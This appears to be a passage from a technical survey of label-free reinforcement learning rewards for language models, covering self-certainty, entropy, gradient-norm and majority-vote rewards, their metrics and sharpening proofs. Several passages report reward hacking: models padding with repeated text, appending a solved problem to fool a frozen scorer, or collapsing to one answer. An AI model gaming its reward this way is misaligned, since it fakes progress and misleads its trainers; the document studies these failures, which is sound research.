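The Intuitor paper tests this by comparing the self-certainty of correct and incorrect MATH-500 responses from the trained models. It uses a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Correct responses had significantly higher self-certainty. The separation was clearest in the model trained with Intuitor, even though that model was also more confident overall.

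This is weaker support for the reward than it seems, because the test pools responses to different problems. A model that is confident on easy problems and less confident on hard ones will pass it. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same problem, so the reward works only if the more confident of those rollouts are better. As evidence for this, Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier work by three of them, in which self-certainty helped to pick good answers from several candidates and helped more as the number of candidates grew.

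Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics questions as the Qwen model. Its MATH-500 score rose from 40.6% to 41.0% with the entropy reward and to 41.6% with log-probability, compared with 52.0% with an answer key. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict individual people's values from statements about them, but its accuracy stayed at about 66%. They suggest that the model's confidence was a poor guide to the right answer in both cases. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they infer the quality of the confidence from the training results.

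Model family alone doesn't explain the results either. Training with self-certainty as the reward raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% when training used an answer key. But Llama-3.2-3B-Base stayed near zero, and Zhao and colleagues think this was because it had never learned the chat format of the prompts. A confidence reward can only rank the responses a model produces, so it doesn't help if none of them is good.

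### Shortcuts through length and repetition

Every confidence formula combines scores from many tokens, and how it combines them determines how a model can raise the reward without reasoning better. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, so its total is −20. If the model appends 100 predictable tokens with an average of −0.01, the total falls slightly to −21, but the mean rises to −0.105. This padding therefore raises a reward based on the mean. It lowers a reward based on the total, which the model can instead raise by leaving things out.

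The easiest way for a model to pad a response is to repeat a sentence. After several copies, the next one is very easy to predict, so each of its tokens has low entropy and high probability. Sequence probability has the opposite weakness of favoring very short responses, because each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1.

Zhao and colleagues observed both effects when they replaced self-certainty with other rewards:

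- With total log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply.
- With mean log-probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer responses, and its performance declined.
- With average negative entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy as with self-certainty, then declined steadily over two passes through the data.

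These comparisons come from the developers of the winning method, but He and colleagues found the same split between shortening and repetition in longer runs. The first result also seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who used the same total log-probability as a reward and reported a gain of almost 17 points. However, they trained a larger model that already specialised in mathematics, and they stopped early, perhaps before any collapse. Experiments with average entropy also don't show how EM-RL's original entropy reward behaves, because that reward sums the entropies, which penalises every additional uncertain token and so discourages padding.

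Self-certainty is an average too, so padding can raise it. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed it with a frozen copy of the base model instead of the model in training. After about 100 updates, the model had learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This easy addition raised its score, but its responses suddenly grew longer and its accuracy collapsed. The model could learn to exploit the frozen copy because its scoring stayed fixed. The collapse did not occur when the current model scored its own responses, since the scoring then changed as the model learned.

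Scoring with the current model did not remove the danger for models of other sizes. Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training with the original settings made this worse. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more rollouts. They also report that Intuitor's responses were longer than those of models trained with an answer key, and interpret this as more detailed reasoning. The sample responses do contain more explanation, but an average that rises with predictable text would favour longer responses even if the added explanation were useless.

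RLSF avoids these shortcuts because its formula does not include the length of the reasoning, but it allows another. If the chain of thought already states "the answer is 28", the model can easily predict the final answer by copying 28, so the gap will be large whether or not 28 is correct.

### A reward from gradients

VIGOR, which Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, measures confidence through the model's parameters. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, a program computes the gradient of the average negative log-probability,

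$$g(y) = \nabla_\theta \left[ -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t) \right]$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient changes the response's probability fastest, and the gradient's norm $\lVert g \rVert_2$ measures how sensitive that probability is to such a move. A small norm suggests that the response already fits the model well.

The norm depends on both the sampled token and the rest of the distribution. This is easiest to see in the gradient with respect to the raw scores (logits) that the model converts into probabilities, instead of the parameters. For one token, this gradient is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the sampled token's entry. In the four-token example, if the program draws a token with the highest probability, the norm is 0.71 for A and 0.12 for B. If it draws an unlikely token from B, the norm is 1.32.

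Length distorts this measure as well. The gradients of individual tokens point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average shrinks as the response grows, much as random errors cancel in a large sample. Wen and colleagues found an average norm of about 180 for responses of around 250 tokens and 90 for those of around 1,000. Four times the length halved the norm, which is what a factor of $1/\sqrt{T}$ predicts. They therefore multiply by $\sqrt{T}$:

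$$S(y) = -\sqrt{T} \, \lVert g(y) \rVert_2$$

Without this correction, responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed.

The last step replaces the scores with ranks. In a group of $G$ rollouts, the worst has rank 0 and the best has rank $G - 1$, and the reward is $R = 2\,\text{rank}/(G-1) - 1$. For eight rollouts, the rewards run in equal steps from −1 to +1, and GRPO turns them into advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Ranking prevents one extreme score from dominating a group, but it also discards the distances between scores, so every prompt produces the same eight advantages even if the gradient norms hardly differ.

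Wen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH with eight rollouts per problem. The averages cover three mathematics and two code benchmarks.

| Model | Training reward | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 48.3 | 17.0 |
| | Answer key | 59.2 | 22.7 |
| | Self-certainty | 57.1 | 26.8 |
| | Gradient norm | 59.1 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 42.6 | 9.7 |
| | Answer key | 67.1 | 31.5 |
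| | Self-certainty | 66.5 | 38.5 |
| | Gradient norm | 69.8 | 40.4 |

The gradient norm did better than self-certainty in all four comparisons. When the 3B model was trained on programming problems instead, the gradient norm did better on mathematics (56.6% against 52.1%) but worse on code (23.6% against 25.4%). Wen and colleagues justify the reward mainly by arguing that small gradients should make training smoother. Smoother training would not explain why the response with the smaller gradient should be correct.

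Their experiments also measure Intuitor's transfer to code a second time. Training the 7B model with self-certainty gave 19.8% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 19.0% that Zhao and colleagues reported. Training it with the answer key gave only 7.4%, compared with 20.0% in the earlier experiments. Whether self-certainty transfers better than an answer key therefore depends heavily on how well the answer-key run goes.

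Transfer to general knowledge was worse. The 3B model scored 36.9% on MMLU-Pro before training. Training with the answer key raised its score to 38.2%, but training with the gradient norm lowered it to 32.7%, and training with self-certainty lowered it to 24.5%. Zhao and colleagues had found almost no change on that test after training the same model with self-certainty.

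## How is agreement with true correctness measured?

Researchers who monitor label-free training with an answer key compare the reward each rollout received with the reward it would have received under the key.

### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

Suppose there are $M$ prompts with $N$ rollouts each. For prompt $i$, let $\hat{y}_i$ be the pseudo-label from the vote and $a_i^*$ the true answer. Let $r_{ij}$ be the majority-vote reward of rollout $j$, and $r^*_{ij}$ its ground-truth reward, which is 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues define four averages:

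$$\text{Label accuracy} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = a_i^*]$$

$$\text{Reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[r_{ij} = r^*_{ij}]$$

$$\text{Majority-vote reward} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}, \qquad \text{Ground-truth reward} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{i,j} r^*_{ij}$$

Label accuracy is measured over prompts and equals maj@N on the training problems, while reward accuracy is measured over rollouts. The mean ground-truth reward equals avg@N. The mean majority-vote reward is the share of a prompt's rollouts that give the most common answer, averaged over prompts. Of the four metrics, only this last one can be computed without ground-truth answers.

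If the majority answer is correct, the majority-vote reward and the answer-key reward agree on every rollout, so they disagree only on prompts where the majority is wrong. On such a prompt, let $w$ be the share of rollouts with the winning wrong answer and $c$ the share with the correct answer. The two rewards disagree on both of these groups and agree on the remaining rollouts, which get 0 from each. The reward accuracy for that prompt is therefore $1 - w - c$.

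The table applies this to three groups of eight rollouts. A, B and C stand for different wrong answers, and A wins the vote each time.

| Group | Answers | Reward accuracy | Majority-vote reward | Ground-truth reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 3 A, 2 correct, 2 B, 1 C | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| Scattered | 2 A, 1 correct, 5 different wrong answers | 5/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Unanimous | 8 A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

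Label accuracy is 0 in all three groups, but reward accuracy ranges from 0 to 5/8.

The last column is the gap between the majority-vote reward and the ground-truth reward (the first minus the second), which He and colleagues use as a sign of reward hacking. It equals $w - c$ on a prompt with a wrong majority and 0 on any other. It can't be negative, because no answer is more frequent than the winner. Even an untrained model has a positive gap if some of its majorities are wrong, so the sign of reward hacking is a gap that grows during training. The gap can also be small when many rewards are wrong. If four of eight rollouts are correct, the other four share a wrong answer, and the tie goes to the wrong answer, the gap is 0 although all eight rewards are wrong.

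### Lucky hits

In the split group, the three correct rewards belong to the rollouts that answered B or C. These answers are wrong but differ from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly receive a 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". He and colleagues use the same term but illustrate it with a correct minority answer that "still receives the appropriate (zero) pseudo-reward". This contradicts their own formula, because that answer would receive a 1 under the answer key. Lucky hits are always wrong answers, and a correct answer that loses the vote counts as a reward error.

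Lucky hits can make reward accuracy much higher than label accuracy. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy started at 37% and reward accuracy at 92%. The most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of the model's predictions, so when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong rollouts differed from it and correctly received no reward. During training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives the model its rewards as messages to read, reports a similar pattern and calls it "lucky reward". Its label accuracy was 16.56% on AIME 2024 and 20.00% on AIME 2025, while its reward accuracy was 71.71% and 73.33%.

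Reward accuracy is 100% on every prompt with a correct majority, so these figures determine the reward accuracy on the remaining prompts. For Zuo and colleagues it is (92 − 37)/(100 − 37), or about 87%. For *TR-ICRL* it is about 66% on AIME 2024 and 67% on AIME 2025.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that a weaker model may produce more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes. This holds only if the mistakes differ. In the octagon group with the wrong majority, five of the eight rollouts made the same mistake, and reward accuracy is 1/8.

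### What reward accuracy misses

Reward accuracy can be high even when a reward is useless. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts. Giving every rollout a 0 has a reward accuracy of 7/8, but the model learns nothing because equal rewards produce no update. Giving every rollout a 1 also produces no update, yet its reward accuracy is only 1/8.

The AIME results look less impressive against this baseline. The correct answer can't be more frequent than the most frequent answer, so at most 16.6% of the Qwen model's initial predictions were correct, and a constant reward of 0 would have been at least 83.4% accurate. Zuo and colleagues measured 12.9% accuracy for this model at a lower temperature. At that accuracy, the baseline would be about 87%, only five points below the vote. The base model in *TR-ICRL* scored 7.9% on AIME 2024. If the rollouts in that paper's experiment were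 about as accurate, a constant 0 would have been right 92% of the time, far more often than the vote in that experiment.

Training depends on whether correct rollouts get higher rewards than the others in their group. The table shows four ways to reward a group with one correct rollout.

| Reward | Reward accuracy | Advantage of the correct rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every rollout | 7/8 | 0 |
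| 1 for every rollout | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 for two wrong rollouts (the scattered group) | 5/8 | −0.58 |
| 1 for the correct rollout and three wrong ones | 5/8 | +1.00 |

The last two rewards are equally accurate, but they change the probability of the correct rollout in opposite directions. The unanimous group has a reward accuracy of 0, but its eight identical rewards leave the model unchanged. The scattered group does more direct harm because it lowers the probability of a correct rollout.

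*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model, a network that imitates human judgments, can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives a model's outputs nearly equal rewards. Training can be faster with a less accurate reward model whose rewards differ more between outputs. GRPO reduces this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, unless the rewards are exactly equal.

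This also limits what lucky hits can explain. In the scattered group, the five lucky hits and the correct rollout all have an advantage of −0.58. Whenever the majority is wrong, every correct rollout has a reward of 0 and a negative advantage, however many lucky hits the group contains. Lucky hits make some wrong answers less likely, but they don't directly favour the correct answer over other answers that lost the vote. If training on a wrong vote helps the model solve that problem, something else must be responsible, and Wilson and colleagues look for it by comparing the directions of whole updates.

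Another option is to compare advantages instead of rewards. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) defines a Corrective Advantage Gap, which measures how much the advantages from a pseudo-label differ from those the true label would give. In the scattered group, the correct rollout has an advantage of −0.58 from the vote and +2.65 from the key, a difference of 3.23. For each lucky hit, the difference is only 0.20. In the unanimous group, the advantages are 0 either way, so there is no gap. Only a limited number of wrong pseudo-labels could be corrected in the study, and correcting those with the largest gaps worked best. Training still collapsed under the other selection methods.

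### Measures for confidence rewards

Reward accuracy is undefined for a confidence reward, because a self-certainty of 24.1 never equals 0 or 1. He and colleagues instead look at the most confident rollout for each prompt and calculate how often it is correct:

$$\text{Label accuracy} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i} r^*_{i,k_i}, \qquad k_i = \arg\max_j s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the confidence reward, so $k_i$ is the most confident rollout for prompt $i$. They also call this label accuracy, although no vote takes place. This metric leaves out the other rollouts, each of which also has an advantage and affects the update.

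Correlations use every rollout. The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a numerical score and a variable that is either 0 or 1, in this case correctness:

$$r_{\text{pb}} = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{\sigma} \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the mean scores of correct and incorrect rollouts, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $p$ is the share of rollouts that are correct. The rank-biserial correlation uses only the order of the scores. It considers every pair of one correct and one incorrect rollout, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the incorrect one scores higher from the share in which the correct one does:

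$$r_{\text{rb}} = P(s_1 > s_0) - P(s_1 < s_0)$$

Both correlations lie between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose eight rollouts have self-certainties equal to the integers from 18 to 25, and those with 22, 23 and 24 are correct. The most confident rollout is wrong, so this prompt counts as a failure in label accuracy. But the correct rollout scores higher in 12 of the 15 correct-incorrect pairs, which gives a rank-biserial correlation of 12/15 − 3/15 = 0.6. The point-biserial correlation is 0.51. If the top score were 40 instead of 25, the order and the rank-biserial correlation would stay the same, but the point-biserial correlation would fall to −0.04.

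GRPO is sensitive to the same outlier. The average advantage of the correct rollouts in a group is exactly

$$r_{\text{pb}} \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is +0.65 in the original example and −0.06 with the outlier. One wildly overconfident mistake is enough to turn the training slightly against the correct rollouts. The point-biserial correlation is therefore the more relevant measure when GRPO uses raw scores. The rank-biserial correlation suits a method like VIGOR, which converts scores to ranks first.

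He et al. tracked the point-biserial correlation for three rewards: token entropy, mean log-probability and sequence probability. For all three, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 gave relatively high correlations and delayed collapse. They omitted the correlation for self-certainty, citing its "scoring characteristics" without explaining further.

### Why pooled correlations mislead

GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so a correlation pooled over prompts, like the test in the Intuitor paper, can have the wrong sign. In the next example, a model is much more confident on an easy problem than on a hard one, but on each problem it is slightly more confident in its wrong rollouts than in its correct ones.

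| Problem | Confidence of correct rollouts | Confidence of wrong rollouts | Point-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 (seven rollouts) | 31 (one rollout) | −1 |
| Hard | 20 (one rollout) | 21 (seven rollouts) | −1 |
| Both together | 28.75 on average | 22.25 on average | +0.70 |

Training on this reward would push the model away from every correct rollout, even though its pooled correlation with correctness is high, at +0.70. On the easy problem, each correct rollout has an advantage of −0.38 and the wrong one has +2.65, while on the hard problem the correct rollout has −2.65.

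*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports rank-biserial correlations between confidence and correctness for programs on LiveCodeBench, with eight responses per problem. It compares two copies of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, one trained with test cases and the other with self-certainty as the reward. All four confidence measures correlated more strongly with correctness in the copy trained with test cases. Training on self-certainty had raised the confidence scores of both correct and incorrect programs, which narrowed the gap between them.

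Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on MATH-500. Both results may be right, since the studies used different models and tasks and the coding model had already begun to collapse. However, both results are pooled.

A better test would be to calculate the correlation within each prompt and average the results. Prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong would drop out, since their correlation is undefined. Measuring the accuracy of the most confident response to each prompt also avoids comparing responses across prompts.

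### Wrong majorities and sampling error

A label accuracy of 37% does not show how many of the wrong votes were due to sampling error and how many to the model's own preference for a wrong answer. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues combine these two sources of error in one formula. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote among $m$ rollouts picks the less probable answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

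$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

If the model prefers the right answer, $U = V$ and sampling is the only source of error. If it prefers the wrong answer, $U = 1 - V$ and the label can be right only through sampling error.

Wang and colleagues also show that sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. If $\rho$ is the probability that a single rollout is correct, then

$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

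The bound is loose. With 65 rollouts and $\rho$ = 0.4, it permits a sampling error of up to 27%, while the true figure is about 5%. Still, it implies that with enough rollouts, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of prompts on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. That share is a property of the model prior, which He and colleagues gauge differently, by how many steps training lasts before it collapses.

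*Label-free steering* (2026) extends the bound to questions with $K$ possible answers. It uses the margin $\Delta$, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. If $\Delta$ is positive, a vote among $G$ rollouts is wrong with probability at most

$$(K - 1) \exp\left(-\frac{G \Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

With two answers, this is the same as the bound from Wang and colleagues. The margin is squared in the exponent, so halving the margin means four times as many rollouts are needed to keep the exponent the same.

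Wang and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with training runs. On AMC, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question. With more rollouts, label accuracy fluctuated less from step to step and test accuracy improved more steadily, as expected if sampling error was shrinking. On AIME 2025, the label accuracy of the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stayed near zero, but the share of rollouts that gave the most frequent answer rose towards 1, and test accuracy eventually fell to zero. Reward accuracy must also have approached zero, since it equals $1 - w - c$ when the majority answer is wrong.

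A large lead in the vote makes sampling error unlikely, but the winner may still be wrong. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, give an example from a model that answers questions about images. Shown a hummingbird, the model answered "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird", the specific name the grading required, in 4. More samples would almost certainly not have changed the winner. A 0/1 vote would have rewarded only 7 of the 32 samples correctly, all of them lucky hits (wrong answers that would have scored 0 because they didn't match "bird"). After training with a reward based on each answer's share of the vote, the model said "bird" in all 32 samples.

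Even with an answer key, a single group of rollouts isn't enough to tell which kind of error occurred. Wilson and colleagues therefore use separate samples to determine whether the model's majority answer to a prompt is correct. They note that this answer can differ from the majority answer in a training group of 16.

A bias is sometimes visible without an answer key because the same answer keeps winning the vote on unrelated problems. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked the final answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base during training with a majority-vote reward and found that the model eventually answered "1" to almost every question, although 1 was correct for only about 2.4% of them. Independent sampling errors would not all have favoured the same number. But this check can find only a bias that affects many problems. If a model counted an octagon's sides among its diagonals, 28 would win that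 vote instead of 20, and the other votes would look normal.

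## Why do these rewards strengthen what the model already prefers?

Training on a majority vote makes the winning answer more likely, and so more likely to win the next vote. This process, called sharpening, concentrates the model's probability on the answers it already prefers. He et al. derive this effect for the majority-vote reward and argue that other intrinsic rewards also produce it.

### How one update changes the odds

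The derivation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so $r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

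$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a majority-vote reward, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for responses with the winning answer and 1 for all others. Let $p$ be the total probability of the winning answer under the reference model, and $p^*$ its probability at the optimum. Then

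$$\frac{p^*}{1 - p^*} = e^{1/\beta} \cdot \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

A full update, one that reaches the optimum, therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 for $\beta = 1$. If $p$ is 0.40, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, so the probability rises to 0.64. Two more full updates, each with the latest model as the reference, raise the probability to 0.83 and then 0.93.

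This calculation does not depend on whether an answer is correct. In the table, one model's most likely answer to the octagon question is the correct one, 20, with probability 0.40. The other model answers 28 with probability 0.40 and 20 with probability 0.30.

| Full updates | Probability of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
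| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The probability of every answer except the most probable one shrinks by the same factor, so the second model's correct answer does not become more likely relative to its other wrong answers. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts from this model is correct falls from 94% to 25%. Over many problems, average accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer was correct before training.

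The repeated gains depend on updating the reference model each round. He and colleagues write the objective with a fixed reference, but their formula for round $k$ uses the current model. If the reference stayed fixed and the same answer kept winning, every round would have the same optimum, and the probability in this example would never exceed 0.64.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

In practice, training takes only a small step towards the optimum before the next vote. Theorem 1 of He and colleagues covers this case, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability $p_k$ rises with every update. Then $p_k$ converges to 1 geometrically with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, so the remaining probability $1 - p_k$ shrinks by that factor with each update. In the limit, the model gives only the initial majority answer, and the responses that reach it keep their relative probabilities from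 the reference model.

These assumptions don't guarantee the conclusion. Suppose the probability of the majority answer starts at 0.40 and each update covers half the remaining distance to 0.60, giving 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on. The probability rises with every update but never reaches 0.60.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption. It writes each update as

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k \, (p^*_{k+1} - p_k)$$

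and requires the step efficiency $\eta_k$, the fraction of the distance to the optimum that the update covers, to stay above some minimum $\eta_{\min} > 0$. This rules out the counterexample, where (with $\beta = 1$) the efficiency drops from 0.41 on the first update to 0.06 on the fourth and keeps falling.

The proof still contains an error. With $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, each update multiplies the remaining probability by

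$$1 - \eta_k \, \frac{(\alpha - 1) \, p_k}{1 + (\alpha - 1) \, p_k}$$

He and colleagues state that this is at most $1 - \eta_{\min}(\alpha - 1)/\alpha$. But the inequality can fail because the fraction is smaller than $(\alpha - 1)/\alpha$ until $p_k = 1$. Since $p_k$ never falls below its starting value $p_0$, evaluating the fraction at $p_0$ and multiplying it by $\eta_{\min}$ gives a valid bound. For $p_0 = 0.40$, $\beta = 1$ and a minimum efficiency of 0.1, each update removes at least 4% of the remaining probability.

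Convergence to 1 is therefore geometric under the stronger assumption, but the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only to full updates, as stated in the appendix. Even for full updates, the rate holds only in the limit. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the three full updates leave 59%, 47% and 41% of the previous gap to 1, approaching $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

The claim about relative probabilities also depends on full updates. A full update multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Small gradient steps may change those proportions, even if the total probability of these responses approaches 1.

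### An earlier proof

Zhang and colleagues had published a similar result in their June 2025 paper on CoVo, under the name "Model Collapse". They claim that gradient ascent on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, and that reward hacking follows if this answer is wrong. They show that the log-probability keeps increasing and cannot exceed 0, then conclude that it converges to 0. This argument has the same gap as Theorem 1, because an increasing quantity can converge to a value below its upper bound.

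Another result in their appendix can fill the gap. It describes a simplified "tabular" model that has a separate adjustable score for each answer and trains in infinitely small steps without a KL penalty. If the most likely answer has probability $p$ and always wins the vote, their equation implies

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2 (1 - p)^2 + p^2 \sum_{a \ne a_{\text{maj}}} \pi(a)^2$$

where the sum runs over the losing answers. The right-hand side is positive whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1, so $p$ cannot settle anywhere below 1.

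However, $p$ approaches 1 slowly. The right-hand side is at most $2p^2(1-p)^2$, so near the end each halving of the remaining probability $1-p$ takes about twice as long as the one before, which is slower than geometric convergence. As $p$ approaches 1, a small gradient step covers a shrinking fraction of the distance to the penalised optimum, so the minimum efficiency that Theorem 1 requires does not exist in this model. A real network shares its parameters across answers and usually trains with an optimiser that rescales each step, so its convergence speed has to be measured experimentally.

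### Do the assumptions hold in training?

He et al. trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The winning answer never changed in 50 steps. Its share of the rollouts started between 6.6% and 15.1%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%. From step 20 to step 50, the other answers' combined share shrank 11- to 44-fold, much faster than the tabular model would suggest. But the winning answer's odds did not grow by the constant factor that full updates would produce. On one problem, they grew by factors of 1.5, 10.7 and 2.0 over three consecutive five-step periods.

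A vote among 1,024 rollouts has very little sampling error. The main experiments use only eight, and in a group that small, an answer with probability 0.30 gets more votes than one with probability 0.40 about 29% of the time. The most probable answer still wins more often than any other, so the reward favours it on average, but the assumption that the same answer wins every vote is false when the top answers have similar probabilities.

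The default settings for the main experiments also leave out the KL penalty. Without it, $\beta$ is zero and the formula for the optimum no longer applies. Any model that always gives the majority answer then earns the highest reward, however it gets there, and only the small steps slow sharpening. He and colleagues also tested a penalty with $\beta = 0.005$, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They blame a conflict between the reward and the penalty, which pull the model back and forth. The closed form suggests a simpler explanation, that the penalty was too weak. Because $e^{1/0.005}$ is about $7 \times 10^{86}$, even an answer with a probability of one in a million would have a probability of almost 1 at the optimum.

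In another test, the model generated eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts once, then was trained for 1,024 updates on those fixed rewards. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 dropped to zero. He et al. take this to confirm that training can reach the optimum. The complete agreement is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not predict the loss of accuracy on other problems.

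Theorem 1 does not explain collapse on the training problems either. It describes how agreement grows around an existing answer, but collapse can replace that answer with another. If the majority answers stayed the same, every prompt with a correct majority would keep its correct rewards, and reward accuracy would approach the initial label accuracy. In some full training runs, reward accuracy instead falls to nearly zero, so majorities that were once right have become wrong. For example, a model in *Don't Peek at the Answer* ended up answering "1" to almost every problem, though 1 can hardly have been its first choice on all of them.

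### Likely answers and likely responses

The idea that models improve without feedback by sharpening is older than these proofs. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) defined sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the model itself. Their main example of a self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the original model.

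Training a model on its own outputs cannot add information about the world. Their explanation for why the model still improves is that it may already have the information but be unable to reach it easily. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known efficient method always works. Training can do part of this search in advance, so that the model later produces high-probability responses directly.

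Strengthening a model's existing preferences helps only if its more likely responses are better. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses and kept the one with the highest log-probability. The selected responses were often more accurate than those from greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues also found that one model's correct MATH responses had higher log-probabilities overall, but the selection result is better evidence for using log-probability as a reward because it compares responses to the same prompt. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected responses also improved accuracy.

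With log-probability as the reward, the closed form becomes a power of the reference distribution. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, point out,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

For $\beta = 1$, this squares each response's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Squaring favours likely responses, whereas a vote favours likely answers, so the two can sharpen the distribution towards different answers. Suppose a model reaches the answer 20 through four different solutions with probability 0.15 each, 28 through one solution with probability 0.30, and 40 through one with probability 0.10. A full update on the vote raises the probability of 20 from 0.60 to 0.80. Squaring instead lowers it to 0.47 and raises the probability of 28 from 0.30 to 0.47. Squaring again raises the probability of 28 to 0.79.

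Like the sequence-probability reward, the power distribution favours short responses. When Chen and colleagues trained a model directly towards it, the responses quickly became very short.

### One formula for several rewards

He and colleagues extend their argument beyond voting by writing most intrinsic rewards in one form:

$$r(x, y) = \psi\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} H(q^i, \pi^i)\right), \qquad H(q, \pi) = -\sum_v q(v) \log \pi(v)$$

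$H$ is the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution $q$ and the model's distribution $\pi$. It is low when the model gives high probability to outcomes that are likely under $q$. The set $I$ contains either the token positions in the response or a single distribution over final answers. The sign $\sigma$ is −1 if the model is rewarded for agreeing with the anchor and +1 if it is rewarded for differing from it, and $\psi$ is an increasing function.

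| Reward | Anchor | Sign | Distribution compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Uniform | +1 | Next token |
| Negative entropy | The model's own distribution | −1 | Next token |
| Mean log-probability | All probability on the sampled token | −1 | Next token |
| Sequence probability | All probability on the sampled token | −1 | Next token |
| Share of the vote (EMPO) | All probability on the rollout's answer | −1 | Final answer |
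| Majority vote | All probability on the rollout's answer | −1 | Final answer, with all probability moved to the most likely one |

With mean log-probability, for example, the anchor puts all its probability on the sampled token $y_t$. The cross-entropy is then $-\log p_t(y_t)$, and the minus sign turns it back into the reward. For EMPO, $\psi$ is the exponential function, which converts the log-probability of the rollout's answer into its probability.

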